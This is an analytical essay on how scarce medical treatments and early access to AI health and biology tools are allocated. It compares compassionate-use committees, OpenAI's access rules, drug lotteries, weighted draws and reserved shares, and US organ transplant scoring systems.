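Of the 159 requests that failed, 144 never reached the committee. Even excluding the 56 patients who had other options, Janssen's screening stopped 88 requests and the committee's review stopped about 15. Janssen's medical criteria may well have been sound, and outside myeloma experts helped to define them, but most refused patients did not get an independent review from the committee.

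The committee also had to choose between patients less often than its founders expected. The FDA approved daratumumab in November 2015, and the shortage eased soon afterwards. During the shortage, the committee sometimes turned down a weak candidate and kept the dose in case a more promising candidate applied the following week.

The members had considered a lottery and first come, first served. BMJ Blogs' *A Novel Approach to Compassionate Use Allocation* (2018) explains that they rejected the lottery because it would ignore differences in how suitable patients were for the drug, and the queue because it favored people with well-informed doctors. The objection to the queue is strong. The objection to the lottery holds for a draw among all applicants, but is much weaker if the draw includes only patients who have already passed the medical tests.

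When patients looked equally suitable, the committee could prefer someone who was much younger, had taken part in a trial, had suffered longer or was the sole support of a dependent. The members knew about Seattle and refused to ask about jobs, income or marriage. But Seattle had also considered dependents, and a patient without any might reasonably object that they have nothing to do with myeloma. The committee rarely needed these tie-breakers, so it never had to defend them in public.

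Johnson & Johnson pays NYU to organise and staff CompAC. A company that balked at spending $50,000 on one child would struggle to fund a committee like this, although small firms could share one. CompAC reviewed only about two requests a week, so a similar committee for a popular diagnostic model could write the rules and hear appeals but could not read every application.

A five-day committee review is a small part of the wait when calls and forms take two months. CompAC promised a recommendation within five working days, and within 24 hours in an emergency. The ethics committee of the University Hospital of Bologna usually decides on compassionate use within 72 hours, according to *Ethics review in compassionate use*.

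The most serious objection is that the company gets the benefit of a university's good name while keeping control. Johnson & Johnson funds the committee, decides which cases it sees and can overrule it. NYU can point out that it chose the members itself, that they are free to publish what they like, and that Janssen consistently followed their recommendations. Those are real safeguards, but once the shortage had eased, Janssen had little to lose by following the recommendations, so its record does not show what it would do with advice it disliked. CompAC went on to review other drugs, and NYU Langone Health says that it now advises the company on other questions about early access "at the company's request". Because the committee sits only when asked, it can't investigate a refusal on its own initiative.

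Janssen also could not tell the committee members how the patients they recommended had fared. The members repeatedly asked for more information, partly to improve their next decisions, but learned only the number of resupply orders, which shows roughly how many patients were still alive and taking the drug. An AI developer could give a committee much better information because the use of its software leaves a record, but it would still need the patients' medical outcomes.

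### How OpenAI chooses early users

OpenAI has published no equivalent of CompAC for its health products. On 7 January 2026 it announced ChatGPT Health, a separate space in ChatGPT where people could connect their medical records and ask about them. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) invited people to join a waiting list and promised access to "a small group of early users". Anyone with a personal account could apply unless they lived in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK. The announcement did not say how many people would get in or how OpenAI would choose them, which could have been at random, in order of application or by how much they already used ChatGPT.

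The company expected to open the service to all users within weeks, but the launch took more than six months, until 23 July, and covered only adults in the US. OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that over 70% of early users' health conversations had taken place outside the dedicated space, so the company let ChatGPT use connected records in any conversation, with permission. This finding is useful for design, but it doesn't show whether anyone's health got better or worse. The page's only other evidence from users is praise from one of them. Physicians had also tested the product before release, but OpenAI recruited them.

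A place on this waiting list was worth much less than a dose of daratumumab. OpenAI says the product is not for diagnosis or treatment, and people without access could still ask ordinary ChatGPT their questions, as hundreds of millions did every week. The unpublished rule matters more as a precedent. If OpenAI used such a rule to allocate access to a system much better than doctors at difficult diagnoses, nobody outside the company could tell whether the places had gone to the sickest applicants or to its best customers.

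OpenAI also allocated access by ability to pay in its July launch. Free users got GPT-5.5 Instant, while paying subscribers got GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI called its strongest model yet for health.

OpenAI has been far more explicit about GPT-Rosalind, a family of models for biology and drug discovery. Researchers use the models in laboratories, not to care for patients, so this isn't early access to medical treatment, but it shows what an AI company's application process can look like. OpenAI restricts the models because someone could use them to develop a biological weapon, so it selects for trustworthiness more than for need.

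When OpenAI released GPT‑Rosalind as a preview in April 2026, only business customers in the US could apply. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) required legitimate research with a clear public benefit, good governance and tight security. Among other things, the application form, OpenAI's *Request access*, required applicants to name a person accountable for safety and show a government ID. IT Brief New Zealand reported that the company opened the preview to eligible organisations worldwide in June. In September, OpenAI ended the preview and made the models generally available to organisations it approves.

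OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* describes the two tiers of access in place by November. The Discovery tier is for everyday work such as reviewing literature and planning experiments, and has stricter monitoring. The Research tier includes the newest model, GPT-6 Rosalind Research, and requires a further review. US university labs have their own application route, unless their university already has a contract with OpenAI, in which case they apply through their university's administrators. At Washington University in St. Louis, WashU IT passes access on to researchers, who therefore need approval from both OpenAI and WashU IT.

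These rules are sensible for a dangerous tool, but they favor large institutions. A pharmaceutical company has a compliance department that can document "insider risk" controls, while a four-person lab studying a rare disease probably doesn't. Pazdur noticed the same pattern among hospitals requesting drugs. OpenAI partly offsets this with the academic route and its *Rosalind Biodefense Program*, which offers free use for work such as disease surveillance.

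OpenAI tells rejected applicants to follow the instructions in their decision notice and to contact customer support if the next step is unclear. It doesn't describe any way to appeal to someone who wasn't involved in the first decision. OpenAI may have good reason to say little about a refusal, because a detailed explanation would help a malicious applicant write a better application. This reason doesn't apply to the ChatGPT Health waiting list, because OpenAI wasn't screening those applicants for malicious intent.

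The usual worry about private control of medicines is that access goes to the richest or best connected patients, or those with the most compelling social media campaigns, as BioSpace's *Novel System To Get Dying Patients An Experimental Cancer Drug Raises Hopes* put it. AI adds the worry that a company can evaluate its own product. A drug company must eventually submit trial data for the FDA to judge. For ChatGPT Health, OpenAI wrote the main benchmark, chose the early users, judged the results and decided when to expand. It may have done all of this well, but outsiders have to rely on OpenAI's own account.

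### The US government's part in model releases

In June 2026 the US government also restricted who could use AI models. An executive order of 2 June disclaimed any power to license them. Ten days later the Commerce Department used export-control law to make Anthropic cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from its two most powerful models (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). Anthropic withdrew both models from the public altogether, and they returned in July.

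OpenAI was about to launch GPT-5.6, the generation of models that would later answer subscribers' health questions. At the government's request, it released the models first to a small group of "trusted partners" on 26 June. The administration cleared a broad launch on about 8 July, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Officials' security concerns therefore also delayed the public's access to a better medical adviser by at least 12 days. That is short next to the six months for ChatGPT Health, but no published rule prevented a longer delay.

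It isn't clear who chose the partners. OpenAI said only that it had told the government they were participating, but PYMNTS reported that the administration had approved them. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, called the approach an "opaque, almost vibes-based system".

The Trump administration finished a "voluntary" framework for reviewing new models in August but did not publish it. The group Protect Democracy sued to obtain it in September. Allen (2026) complains in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* that the government is now choosing which customers get access. In October, Conner (2026) wrote in the Lawfare article *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI…* that it was still unclear which models the framework covers. A hospital therefore can't know whether a medical use would count in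 favor of earlier access.

Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress article, which is openly hostile to the administration. Conner concedes there that the administration's action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, but asks Congress to require disclosure and court review whenever a government restricts a model. That seems right even for someone who trusts the officials involved, because a government that has to act fast and in secret against a dangerous model can still explain itself to a judge afterwards.

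### How the gatekeepers compare

| Gatekeeper | Criteria published? | Reasons given? | Appeal? | Interests declared? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seattle committee | No fixed criteria | No | None known | No, members were anonymous |
| Chimerix | No clear rule | Yes, time and money | Only public pressure | Commercial interest obvious |
| CompAC and Janssen | Yes, though the committee's principles came out after the pilot | Unclear | Doctors could return with new information | Funding disclosed |
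| OpenAI, ChatGPT Health | Eligibility only | None described | None described | Commercial interest obvious |
| OpenAI, GPT-Rosalind | Yes, in broad terms | Decision notice, contents not public | None described | Commercial interest obvious |
| US government | No | Partly | Courts, in principle | No |

The programmes in the table are weakest on appeals, and AI companies have the least excuse. A patient in Cape Town who wins an appeal for dialysis takes one of 148 places from somebody else, whereas a developer can usually add a place for a hospital that wins an appeal for early access to software. Appeals still take someone's time, and a safety cap can't grow without limit, but a company could reserve a few places for successful appeals without taking anyone else's.

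A gatekeeper that met all four criteria could still be unfair to people who never applied. When CompAC's members looked at the details they had hidden from themselves, they found that a few doctors had sent most of the requests and some countries had sent far more than others. The form was in English, and many doctors may not have known they could ask. Removing names protected only the patients whose requests arrived, so it didn't help those whose doctors had never heard of the drug.

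## Drug lotteries and what random selection makes possible

In a lottery, someone still has to decide who may enter, but the selection among entrants is random. CompAC's members rejected a lottery, but other companies and hospitals have drawn lots, usually because they had far too little of a drug and no ranking of patients they could easily defend.

### Betaseron and Zolgensma

In July 1993 the FDA approved Betaseron, the first drug shown to work against multiple sclerosis, a disease in which the immune system damages the nerves. In a trial of 372 patients whose symptoms came and went, those injecting it every other day had fewer and shorter relapses. About 100,000 Americans had this form of the disease, but the distributor, Berlex Laboratories, could supply only 20,000 of them.

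The Los Angeles Times' *Lottery Set Up for Dispensing New MS Drug* describes the rules. Neurologists registered eligible patients by 15 September, and a computer then put the list in random order. Age, address and income did not affect a patient's place, and Berlex charged on a sliding scale, with some patients paying nothing. Lewin (1994), in *Experimental Drug is Prize In a Highly Unusual Lottery*, put the number of entrants at 67,000, so about three in ten could expect the drug in the first round. Berlex thought it would have enough for everyone by about 1995, so the draw mostly determined who had to wait. The Independent reported that supplies after the first allocation would go to whoever asked first, which would again have favoured patients with well-informed doctors.

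Patients were angry and sad about the plan, according to the Roanoke Times' *MS Patients Angered by Plan for Drug Lottery* (1993), while doctors and ethicists called it a reasonable compromise. Arthur Caplan, who later chaired CompAC, told the Los Angeles Times that it was "commendable". Stephen Reingold of the National Multiple Sclerosis Society wished the manufacturer had stockpiled the drug before its trials ended, but doubted anyone could reasonably expect that. His complaint was about the shortage, which a different allocation rule would not have fixed.

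Winning the lottery also didn't guarantee treatment. BioCentury's *Conflicting interests intersect on Betaseron* (1994) reported sales of only $4 million for 1993, which the company blamed on insurance problems. At about $10,000 per person per year, $4 million would pay for three months of treatment for roughly 1,600 people.

The stakes were higher in the draw for Zolgensma, a one-off gene therapy for spinal muscular atrophy (SMA), a disease that destroys the nerve cells that control muscles. Babies with the most common severe form usually die or need permanent ventilation before age two. Advisory Board (2020) reported that Novartis charged $2.1 million for a dose in the US and that some families in other countries were raising money to buy one there.

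In January 2020 AveXis, the Novartis company that made AVXS-101, began giving doses away by lottery in countries that had not yet approved the drug. Its *AVXS-101 Managed Access Program* (AveXis, 2020) promised 50 doses for the first half of the year and up to 100 for all of 2020. Doctors had to apply, and only children under two were eligible. AveXis said that only one site was licensed to make the drug. An independent bioethics committee helped write the terms, which were meant not to favor one child or country over another.

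Some ethicists defended the draw because money and connections couldn't improve a patient's chances. Many patient groups disliked it. The British group TreatSMA was "yet to be convinced" that a lottery was appropriate for a disease as severe as spinal muscular atrophy (SMA), and thought it was probably illegal in the UK, according to Fierce Pharma. SMA Europe called the scheme inappropriate in PMLive's *Novartis faces criticism over Zolgensma 'health lottery'*. Lotteries had provoked similar anger in the mid-1990s, when Merck and Hoffmann-La Roche used them to allocate early HIV drugs. Robin Gorna of the Terrence Higgins Trust, a British AIDS charity, told The Independent that this was "inhuman".

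Citeline's *Novartis 'Urgently' Working To Improve Zolgensma Access Program* found doctors and families in Latin America and Asia far more receptive to the program than those in Europe. AveXis warned that bad press might discourage other companies from giving away gene therapies at all. The warning was self-serving but could also be true.

The patient groups were right that urgency mattered. The drug can't restore nerve cells that have already died, so a few weeks' delay can leave a child unable to sit up. A child who turned two without winning also lost the chance of treatment for good, whereas someone who drew a late place in the Betaseron lottery could expect the drug in a year or two. But ranking babies in dozens of countries by urgency would have meant relying on reports from their own doctors, who had a strong incentive to make each case sound desperate.

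### Pittsburgh's weighted draw for remdesivir

In May 2020 the FDA authorised emergency use of the antiviral remdesivir for people in hospital with severe Covid-19. The University of Pittsburgh Medical Center (UPMC), a large hospital group, didn't have enough of it. Its doctors, with ethicists and economists, designed a weighted lottery, which gave some patients better odds than others. White, McCreary and colleagues believe this was the first time a weighted lottery was used to allocate a scarce treatment in clinical medicine (*A Multicenter Weighted Lottery to Equitably Allocate Scarce COVID-19 Therapeutics*, 2022).

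Each day the allocation team got an automatic list of newly admitted patients with Covid and called their doctors to check who was eligible. Patients from all 21 hospitals went into the same draw, once each. The team worked out each patient's chance of getting the drug, say 75%, and then generated a random number from 1 to 100. The patient got the drug if the number was 75 or lower.

| Group | Adjustment to odds | Average chance in a plain draw | Average chance in the weighted draw |
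|---|---|---|---|
| Lives in a disadvantaged neighbourhood | +25% | 48% | 57% |
| Essential worker | +25% | 47% | 60% |
| Expected to die within a year of another illness | −50% | 42% | 26% |
| On a ventilator or artificial lung | −50% | 70% | 57% |

The team added the last adjustment when evidence emerged that remdesivir did less for these patients. Over 24 days of shortage, 55 of 93 eligible patients got the drug, including 61% of the Black patients and 59% of the white patients. Pennsylvania's rules barred the team from considering race, and the neighbourhood weight was partly an indirect substitute for it. White and colleagues acknowledge that equal access may still not be fair if Covid has hit one group harder.

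Douglas White, who led the work, said in Kolata (2020), *Who Gets the Covid-19 Vaccine First?*, that patients had accepted the results even when they lost. He guessed they did so because the same open rule applied to a hospital president and a homeless person. This is the designer's own impression, and families in a pandemic had little opportunity to object. UPMC's *Remdesivir scarce resource FAQ and Delivering Serious News* (2020) gave doctors a script for communicating the results, which explained that a separate team, following state rules, had run the draw.

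Most people who haven't been through a medical lottery seem to dislike the idea. In *Lottery or Triage?*, Thomas, Roope and colleagues (2025) asked 15,380 people in 14 countries about a clinic with 500 vaccine doses for 1,000 nurses. Half the respondents read that the clinic would draw names, and the other half read that independent doctors would choose the nurses likely to benefit most. On a scale from 0 to 100, average agreement was 37 for the draw and 61 for the doctors' choice, which scored higher in every country. Because the survey compared a draw among all the nurses with selection by benefit, it doesn't show what people think of drawing lots among patients whom doctors can't rank. An earlier experiment with Dutch students, described in the same paper, comes closer to testing that. Most of the students judged two dying patients equally deserving of one hospital bed, but only 17% chose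 to toss a coin for it.

### Equal claims and unequal needs

Those students presumably thought that picking one of two equal patients was no worse than tossing a coin. The philosopher John Broome disagrees. Broome (1984), in *Selecting people randomly*, asked when fairness requires a random choice, and his answer became the standard defence of lotteries. As Piller, in *Treating Broome Fairly*, reconstructs it, the argument goes roughly like this:

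1. Some people have a claim to a good, meaning that others owe it to them and would not merely be doing something useful by providing it.
2. Fairness requires treating claims in proportion to their strength, so equal claims should get equal treatment.
3. If two patients have equal claims to one dose, the only way to treat them with complete equality is to give it to neither.
4. That would be a terrible waste, so someone should get the dose, at some cost in fairness.
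5. Drawing lots reduces this cost, because both patients get the same chance even though only one gets the dose.

Broome thinks fairness is purely a comparison between people and only one of the things that matter. The third step may therefore sound perverse, but it is compatible with the obvious point that a doctor should treat one of the patients. Piller also rejects a common reading of the fifth step, on which a chance of the drug partly satisfies the loser's claim. A patient who loses the lottery and dies has gained nothing from the chance. Piller's point is that the procedure treated the two patients alike, which is a fact about how the doctor behaved and doesn't depend on what a chance is worth to the patient.

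The obvious objection is that patients' claims are seldom equal. Another philosopher, Brad Hooker, imagines one person who needs a medicine to save a life and another who needs it to save a little finger. If the life matters a thousand times as much, a strictly proportional lottery would still give the medicine to the second person about once in a thousand draws. Hooker finds that absurd. Piller replies that Broome wouldn't hold a lottery in that case, because the unfairness of the weaker claim winning would outweigh the fairness of giving it a chance. On this view, lotteries are for claims of similar strength.

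Fumagalli (2021), in *We Should Not Use Randomization Procedures to Allocate Scarce Life-Saving Resources*, thinks this leaves very few cases for lotteries, because exact ties almost never happen and doctors can usually rank patients at least roughly by need and likely benefit. Fumagalli thinks they should give the treatment to whoever ranks highest. Broome's defenders say rough equality is enough to justify a lottery, since a patient whose claim is 49 to another's 51 shouldn't be left with no chance. Fumagalli answers that they have never said how small the difference has to be.

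That is a fair criticism, but it applies to ranking too. A doctor who ranks one patient above another also has to know that the difference is real, and a committee that is sure of its ranking can be badly wrong, as Seattle's probably was. Fumagalli advises an uncertain decision-maker to gather more information. That is often possible for dialysis or a ventilator, but there is no information about who benefits from a new diagnostic system until people have used it. Giving it first to the patients a committee expects to benefit is a poor way to test the committee's judgment. The case for a lottery is therefore stronger for an untested treatment than for a proven one, and it weakens as results come in. The University of Pittsburgh's *Model hospital policy for allocating scarce COVID meds* (2020) is consistent with this. It gives priority to any group with clear evidence of a larger benefit,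 and uses a weighted lottery or reserved shares when there still isn't enough for everyone eligible.

### Weights and reserved shares

A weighted lottery lets differences in need count without deciding everything. Jansen and Wall (2021), in *Weighted Lotteries and the Allocation of Scarce Medications for Covid-19*, recommend it as a way to balance a patient's occupation, disadvantage and potential to benefit. Suppose a developer has 1,000 early-access places for a diagnostic system and 4,000 applicants. Of these, 1,000 live far from any specialist, and the published rule gives them a weight of 1.5. Let *p* be the chance of everyone else. Then:

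3,000 × *p* + 1,000 × 1.5 × *p* = 1,000

So *p* is 1,000 ÷ 4,500, or about 22%, and each remote applicant has a chance of about 33%. Remote applicants would get about 333 places on average, compared with 250 in a plain draw.

This sum is easy to get wrong. The sample policy in the Pennsylvania Department of Health's *Ethical Allocation Framework for Emerging Treatments of COVID-19* divides the supply by the number of patients, then multiplies the result by each group's weight. In this example, that would give most applicants a 25% chance and remote applicants a 37.5% chance, which adds up to 1,125 places, more than the supply. Pennsylvania's lower weights for dying patients would offset some of the excess, and the policy lets hospitals recalculate as they go. A developer with a fixed cap should set the chances at the start so that they add up to the number of places.

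Justifying the weight of 1.5 is a harder problem, because no one can measure how much stronger a remote patient's claim is. Critics of Broome have emphasized this. The weight is a political choice, like a tax rate, and can be defended or changed in the same way. Publishing it at least lets people argue about it. A committee that "takes distance into account" also applies some weight, but its members may not know what it is.

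Reserved shares avoid the need to rank everyone on a single scale. The economists Parag Pathak, Tayfun Sönmez, Utku Ünver and Bumin Yenmez proposed them in 2020 for rationing vaccines, ventilators and antiviral drugs. The hospital divides its supply into parts, each with its own order of priority. One part might go to the sickest patients, another to health workers and the rest to everybody by lottery, so nobody has to score a nurse's job against the severity of a patient's illness. *A Novel Approach to Equitable Distribution of Scarce Therapeutics* (Pathak, Ünver and colleagues, 2021) describes a hospital system that used reserved shares for Covid antibodies.

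The four economists showed that the order in which the hospital fills the reserved and open places matters a great deal. Suppose the developer reserves 200 of the 1,000 places for remote applicants, and each applicant keeps one lottery number throughout. If it fills the reserved places first, they go to the 200 remote applicants with the best numbers, nearly all of whom would have won an open place anyway. The remaining remote applicants have worse numbers, so few of them win open places, and the reserve changes almost nothing. If the developer fills the open places first, the reserved ones go to remote applicants who would otherwise have lost.

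| Rule | Places for 1,000 remote applicants | Places for 3,000 others |
|---|---|---|
| Plain draw | 250 | 750 |
| Weight of 1.5 | 333 | 667 |
| 200 places reserved and filled first | 250 | 750 |
| 200 places reserved and filled last | 400 | 600 |

A developer could therefore announce that it had reserved a fifth of its places for remote patients and, perhaps without realising it, give them no advantage. Reserving about 111 places and filling them last would give remote patients the same odds as the weight of 1.5. In a small draw, the reserve is safer because it guarantees them a minimum number of places. With ten places and a weight of 1.5, remote patients would get at most one place in about one draw in ten.

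### The comparison group that a draw creates

Transplant services use queues and priority scores, which can also be fair, but a lottery has the practical advantage of letting researchers measure the effect of winning. Because only luck separates the winners from the losers, any later difference between the two groups that is too large to be chance must come from winning.

British researchers used random selection in a trial of streptomycin, the first antibiotic that worked against tuberculosis. In 1946 the drug came from the US, and Britain was short of dollars. The Medical Research Council, which controlled most of the British supply, gave some to patients with forms of the disease that were almost always fatal. It didn't have nearly enough for everyone with tuberculosis of the lungs, so it ran a trial with 107 patients aged 15 to 30 who had severe disease in both lungs. The statistician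 Austin Bradford Hill used a list of random numbers to prepare sealed envelopes containing the treatment assignments. 55 patients were assigned to streptomycin and bed rest, and 52 to bed rest alone, the usual treatment.

After six months, 4 of the 55 patients on streptomycin had died, against 14 of the 52 on bed rest. The Medical Research Council published the results in 1948. Hill later argued that with so little of the drug available it would have been unethical *not* to run a controlled trial, since most patients would go without it anyway. Scarcity made it acceptable to withhold the drug, but it didn't require random numbers. Hill wanted those mainly to stop doctors from steering the patients they thought promising towards the drug. The trial would fail a modern ethics review, because the patients on bed rest didn't know they were in it. The early result also overstated the drug's lasting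 benefit. The bacteria often became resistant, and after five years 32 patients in the streptomycin group had died and 35 in the other.

Oregon set up its lottery to share out places, and the research came afterwards. In 2008 the state had money to add about 10,000 people to a Medicaid programme, which provided public health insurance for adults on low incomes. About 90,000 signed up, so the state drew names. Roughly 35,000 people won the right to apply, but many never sent in the forms or did not qualify, and only about 30% of the winners got insurance this way. Some losers got Medicaid by other routes. Winning raised a person's chance of having Medicaid by about 25 percentage points.

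A team led by the economists Amy Finkelstein and Katherine Baicker compared the lottery's winners with its losers. In the first year, Medicaid increased people's use of care, reduced their medical debts and made them more likely to describe their health as good. About two-thirds of the improvement in self-reported health appeared within weeks, before most people could have had much treatment, so some of it was probably relief. After about two years, the researchers examined over 12,000 people in person. Medicaid had cut the rate of depression by about 9 percentage points and nearly eliminated ruinous medical bills. It had no clear effect on blood pressure, cholesterol or blood sugar, though the results couldn't rule out a useful improvement. It also increased visits to emergency departments, which many supporters had expected it to reduce.

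These findings were awkward for both sides of American health politics, and they would have been easy to dismiss if the state had enrolled the first 10,000 applicants. White had hoped to learn from remdesivir lotteries in a similar way. In *A Proposed Lottery System to Allocate Scarce COVID-19 Medications*, White and Angus (2020) called for statewide draws combined with a registry of patient outcomes. The published account of Pittsburgh's draw covers who got the drug but not how they fared, and 93 patients would have been too few to show much.

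Weights make the comparison slightly harder. In the example above, remote applicants make up 33% of the winners but only 22% of the losers. If remote patients tend to be sicker, the winners will look worse for reasons unrelated to the tool. Evaluators can correct for this by comparing remote winners with remote losers, doing the same for the other applicants, and then combining the results. Oregon's researchers had to make a similar adjustment because people in larger households had better odds.

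### Running the numbers on an AI waiting list

Many people who win a drug lottery will not receive the drug. In December 2021 UPMC ran another weighted draw, for an antibody treatment that protected people with very weak immune systems from Covid. It had 450 doses for 10,834 people, and gave two entries each to those from disadvantaged neighbourhoods. McCreary, Essien and colleagues (2023), in *Weighted Lottery to Equitably Allocate Scarce Supply of COVID-19 Monoclonal Antibody*, found that only 125 of the 450 winners received the drug. Another 181 declined it and 86 never answered the phone. The extra entries increased the number of Black patients selected, but only 3 of the 41 Black winners received the drug, compared with 118 of 402 white winners. The draw decided who would be offered the drug, but it exposed several other problems, including out-of-date records and the cost of the injection.

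When some winners don't use the tool, the right method is to compare all the winners with all the losers and then adjust for how many people used it. Comparing only the winners who used the tool with the losers would bring back the selection bias that the draw removed, because people who take up an offer differ from people who ignore it.

Suppose that six months after a draw for an AI diagnostic tool, the share of people with a correct diagnosis is 1.2 percentage points higher among winners than among losers. If 60% of winners used the tool, the whole gap must come from them, because winning made no difference to the other 40%. The average effect on users is therefore 1.2 ÷ 0.6, or 2 percentage points.

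This holds only if losers have no access to the tool and winning affects patients only through their use of it. The first condition is likely to fail for almost any popular AI product, because patients who lose can borrow a login, change hospitals or wait for a competitor to release something similar. Losing a gene therapy draw is harder to get around because the treatment costs $2.1 million. The second condition fails if, for example, the developer also gives winners a nurse to call, or the good news prompts them to book an appointment they had been putting off.

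If we know how many losers use the tool, we can still calculate its effect by dividing the gap in outcomes by the *difference* in use between the groups. In the table, the tool's true effect is always 2 points and 60% of winners use it.

| Losers who use the tool | Gap between winners and losers | Gap ÷ 60% | Gap ÷ difference in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.2 points | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 20% | 0.8 points | 1.3 | 2.0 |
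| 40% | 0.4 points | 0.7 | 2.0 |
| 60% | 0 | 0 | No answer |

A developer that ignored leakage would underestimate its tool's effect. The corrected estimate covers just the people who used the tool only because they won. Losers who go to the trouble of finding it elsewhere may have the most to gain, but the draw can't measure the effect on them.

Sample size is a more basic problem. With 1,000 winners and 3,000 losers, and about half of patients correctly diagnosed, chance alone could easily produce a gap of 3.6 points in either direction, so a gap of 1.2 points would be indistinguishable from zero. To detect it reliably, researchers would need around 18,000 winners and 54,000 losers, or a little over twice as many of each if a fifth of the losers found the tool elsewhere. A waiting list for a consumer product could be that large, but a hospital pilot would have to look for a larger effect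 or pool its draw with those of other hospitals.

OpenAI could have gathered such evidence from its waiting list for ChatGPT Health. During the six months before the launch, a random draw among applicants who had agreed to share their medical outcomes would have placed little burden on the company. But the losers still had ordinary ChatGPT, so the comparison would have measured the benefit of connecting medical records to a chatbot, not whether a chatbot is better than none. That may be the more useful comparison for a hospital whose patients already use chatbots. Researchers would still need to ask the losers which tools and versions they had used, because free chatbots may improve during the study.

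## Waiting lists and scores in organ transplantation

Transplant services rank patients rather than drawing lots for organs, mainly because some people on a waiting list will die much sooner than others. The US has had a national ranking since the 1980s and records what happens to the people on it. Those records show that several rules that seemed fair at first unintentionally favored some patients over others.

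### From referral to offer

A patient can't join the US list directly. The steps are roughly these:

1. A doctor or dialysis clinic refers the patient to a transplant hospital.
2. The hospital tests whether the patient could survive the operation, and checks their insurance and who would look after them at home.
3. A committee at the hospital decides whether to list the patient.
4. The hospital registers the patient with the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which writes the allocation rules under federal supervision.
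5. When a donor dies, a computer ranks the compatible patients for each organ. This ranking is the "match run".
6. A local procurement organisation offers the organ down the ranking, and each patient's surgeon accepts or declines.

Most arguments about fairness concern the fifth step, but many people never reach it. More than half a million Americans are on dialysis, but only about 90,000 are waiting for a kidney. Some of the others are too ill for surgery, but Rachel Patzer's team found that the typical dialysis clinic in Georgia had referred only about a quarter of its patients within a year, and some had referred nobody. Experts cited in ConsultantLive's *OPTN Policy Gave Back Time, Increased Transplants for Black Kidney Candidates* still see getting onto the list as a major barrier. The second step also removes people who lack money or a relative at home, criteria that seem similar to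 those used by Seattle's dialysis committee.

Patients can also lose out after joining the list, because surgeons decline organs on their behalf. *Arizona woman's 3-year wait for an intestine* (Neergaard, 2026) describes the case of Katherine Screws of Phoenix, who lost her small intestine in a car crash. Her hospital predicted a transplant in about six months, but she waited three years. Then a procurement organisation showed her how much hospitals differ in the organs they accept. She joined the list at a second hospital across the country and had her transplant within weeks.

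Intestine transplants are an extreme case, since only 88 Americans received one in 2025. But Syed Ali Husain of NYU Langone Health told Neergaard that how quickly patients get a kidney transplant varies about 16-fold between hospitals. Some surgeons have more experience with kidneys from older, sicker donors. The American Society of Nephrology adds that OPTN judges hospitals partly by how their transplants turn out, so a hospital may protect its record by refusing a mediocre kidney that would still be better for the patient than dialysis. About one in five donated organs goes unused.

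### Waiting time, urgency and survival

Kidneys are allocated mainly by waiting time. Candidates get one point for each year they wait, and children, former living donors and people who are hard to match get extra points. The best fifth of kidneys go first to the candidates likely to live longest. Waiting time can start when the patient begins dialysis. *Care of Adults with Advanced Chronic Kidney Disease* explains that it can also start when kidney function falls below 20 on a scale where a healthy young adult scores about 100.

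Until 2014, a patient's waiting time began only when a hospital listed them. OPTN then began counting from the first dialysis session, a change described in *United Network for Organ Sharing (UNOS) Database Analysis*. A patient whose clinic refers them three years after they start dialysis now joins the list with three years' credit. This was a good improvement, but it doesn't help patients whose clinics never refer them.

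Liver patients have no equivalent of dialysis, so a long queue kills the sickest of them. Waiting time nonetheless counted heavily until 2002, and doctors listed patients early to build it up. OPTN then adopted the Model for End-Stage Liver Disease (MELD), which estimates the risk of dying within three months from three blood tests:

MELD = 3.78 ln(bilirubin) + 11.2 ln(INR) + 9.57 ln(creatinine) + 6.43

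Bilirubin is a pigment that a healthy liver clears, INR measures how slowly the blood clots, and creatinine rises as the kidneys fail. The natural logarithm (ln) means that doubling a result adds the same number of points wherever it starts. For a patient with results of 3.0, 1.8 and 1.5:

(3.78 × 1.099) + (11.2 × 0.588) + (9.57 × 0.405) + 6.43 ≈ 21

In an early study, about 20% of hospital patients who scored 20 to 29 died within three months, as did more than half of those who scored 30 to 39. New registrations fell by about 12% in 2002, presumably because joining the waiting list early no longer helped.

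OPTN added blood sodium to the MELD score in 2016 and replaced that version with MELD 3.0 in July 2023. The newer formula also uses albumin, a protein the liver makes, and gives women 1.33 extra points. Creatinine comes from muscle, and women usually have less muscle than men, so a woman with failing kidneys can have a creatinine level that would look healthy in a man. The old score therefore understated women's risk. If the patient above also has a sodium level of 132 and an albumin level of 3.0, the MELD 3.0 score is about 24 for a man and 26 for a woman.

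Three or five blood tests can't measure every risk a patient faces. A patient with liver cancer may have fairly normal results and still lose the chance of a transplant if the tumor spreads. A national board of doctors therefore grants "exception" scores, using the guidance described in OPTN's *Review of National Liver Review Board NLRB diagnoses*. Minutes from OPTN (2025) show a proposal to give patients who need several abdominal organs a starting score of 40, close to the top of the ranking, until a new composite system for livers is ready.

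Lungs are already allocated by a composite score. Before 2005, they were allocated mostly by waiting time. The Lung Allocation Score then combined predictions of how many days a patient would live in the next year with a transplant and without one.

Raw score = days with a transplant − 2 × days without one

Subtracting the days a patient is expected to live without a transplant from the days expected with one gives the benefit of the operation. The score subtracts the days without a transplant a second time to give extra weight to urgency. A patient expected to live 300 days with new lungs and 100 without them scores 100, and therefore has priority over a patient expected to live 350 days with them and 300 without, who scores −250.

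In March 2023 OPTN replaced this with a score out of 100. Urgency and expected five-year survival are worth up to 25 points each. Another 25 points are reserved for children and former living donors, 15 depend on how hard the patient is to match, and 10 depend on travel and logistics. The new score put patients with blood type O at a disadvantage, because they can only receive type O lungs, which patients of any blood type can also use. OPTN corrected the points for blood type that September.

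### How patients and hospitals work the rules

Screws improved her chances by joining a second list, which is legal and takes money. Steve Jobs lived in California but received a liver in Memphis in 2009. Raymond Givens of Columbia University found that about 12% of kidney candidates between 2000 and 2013 had joined more than one list. They were richer, more often privately insured and more likely to get a transplant than other candidates. *How the US organ transplant system works and what to ask* (Neergaard, 2026) points patients to public data on each hospital's waiting times, which should help those who didn't know they could look elsewhere. But unless the second hospital accepts organs that other hospitals would waste, a better-informed patient mostly moves ahead of somebody else.

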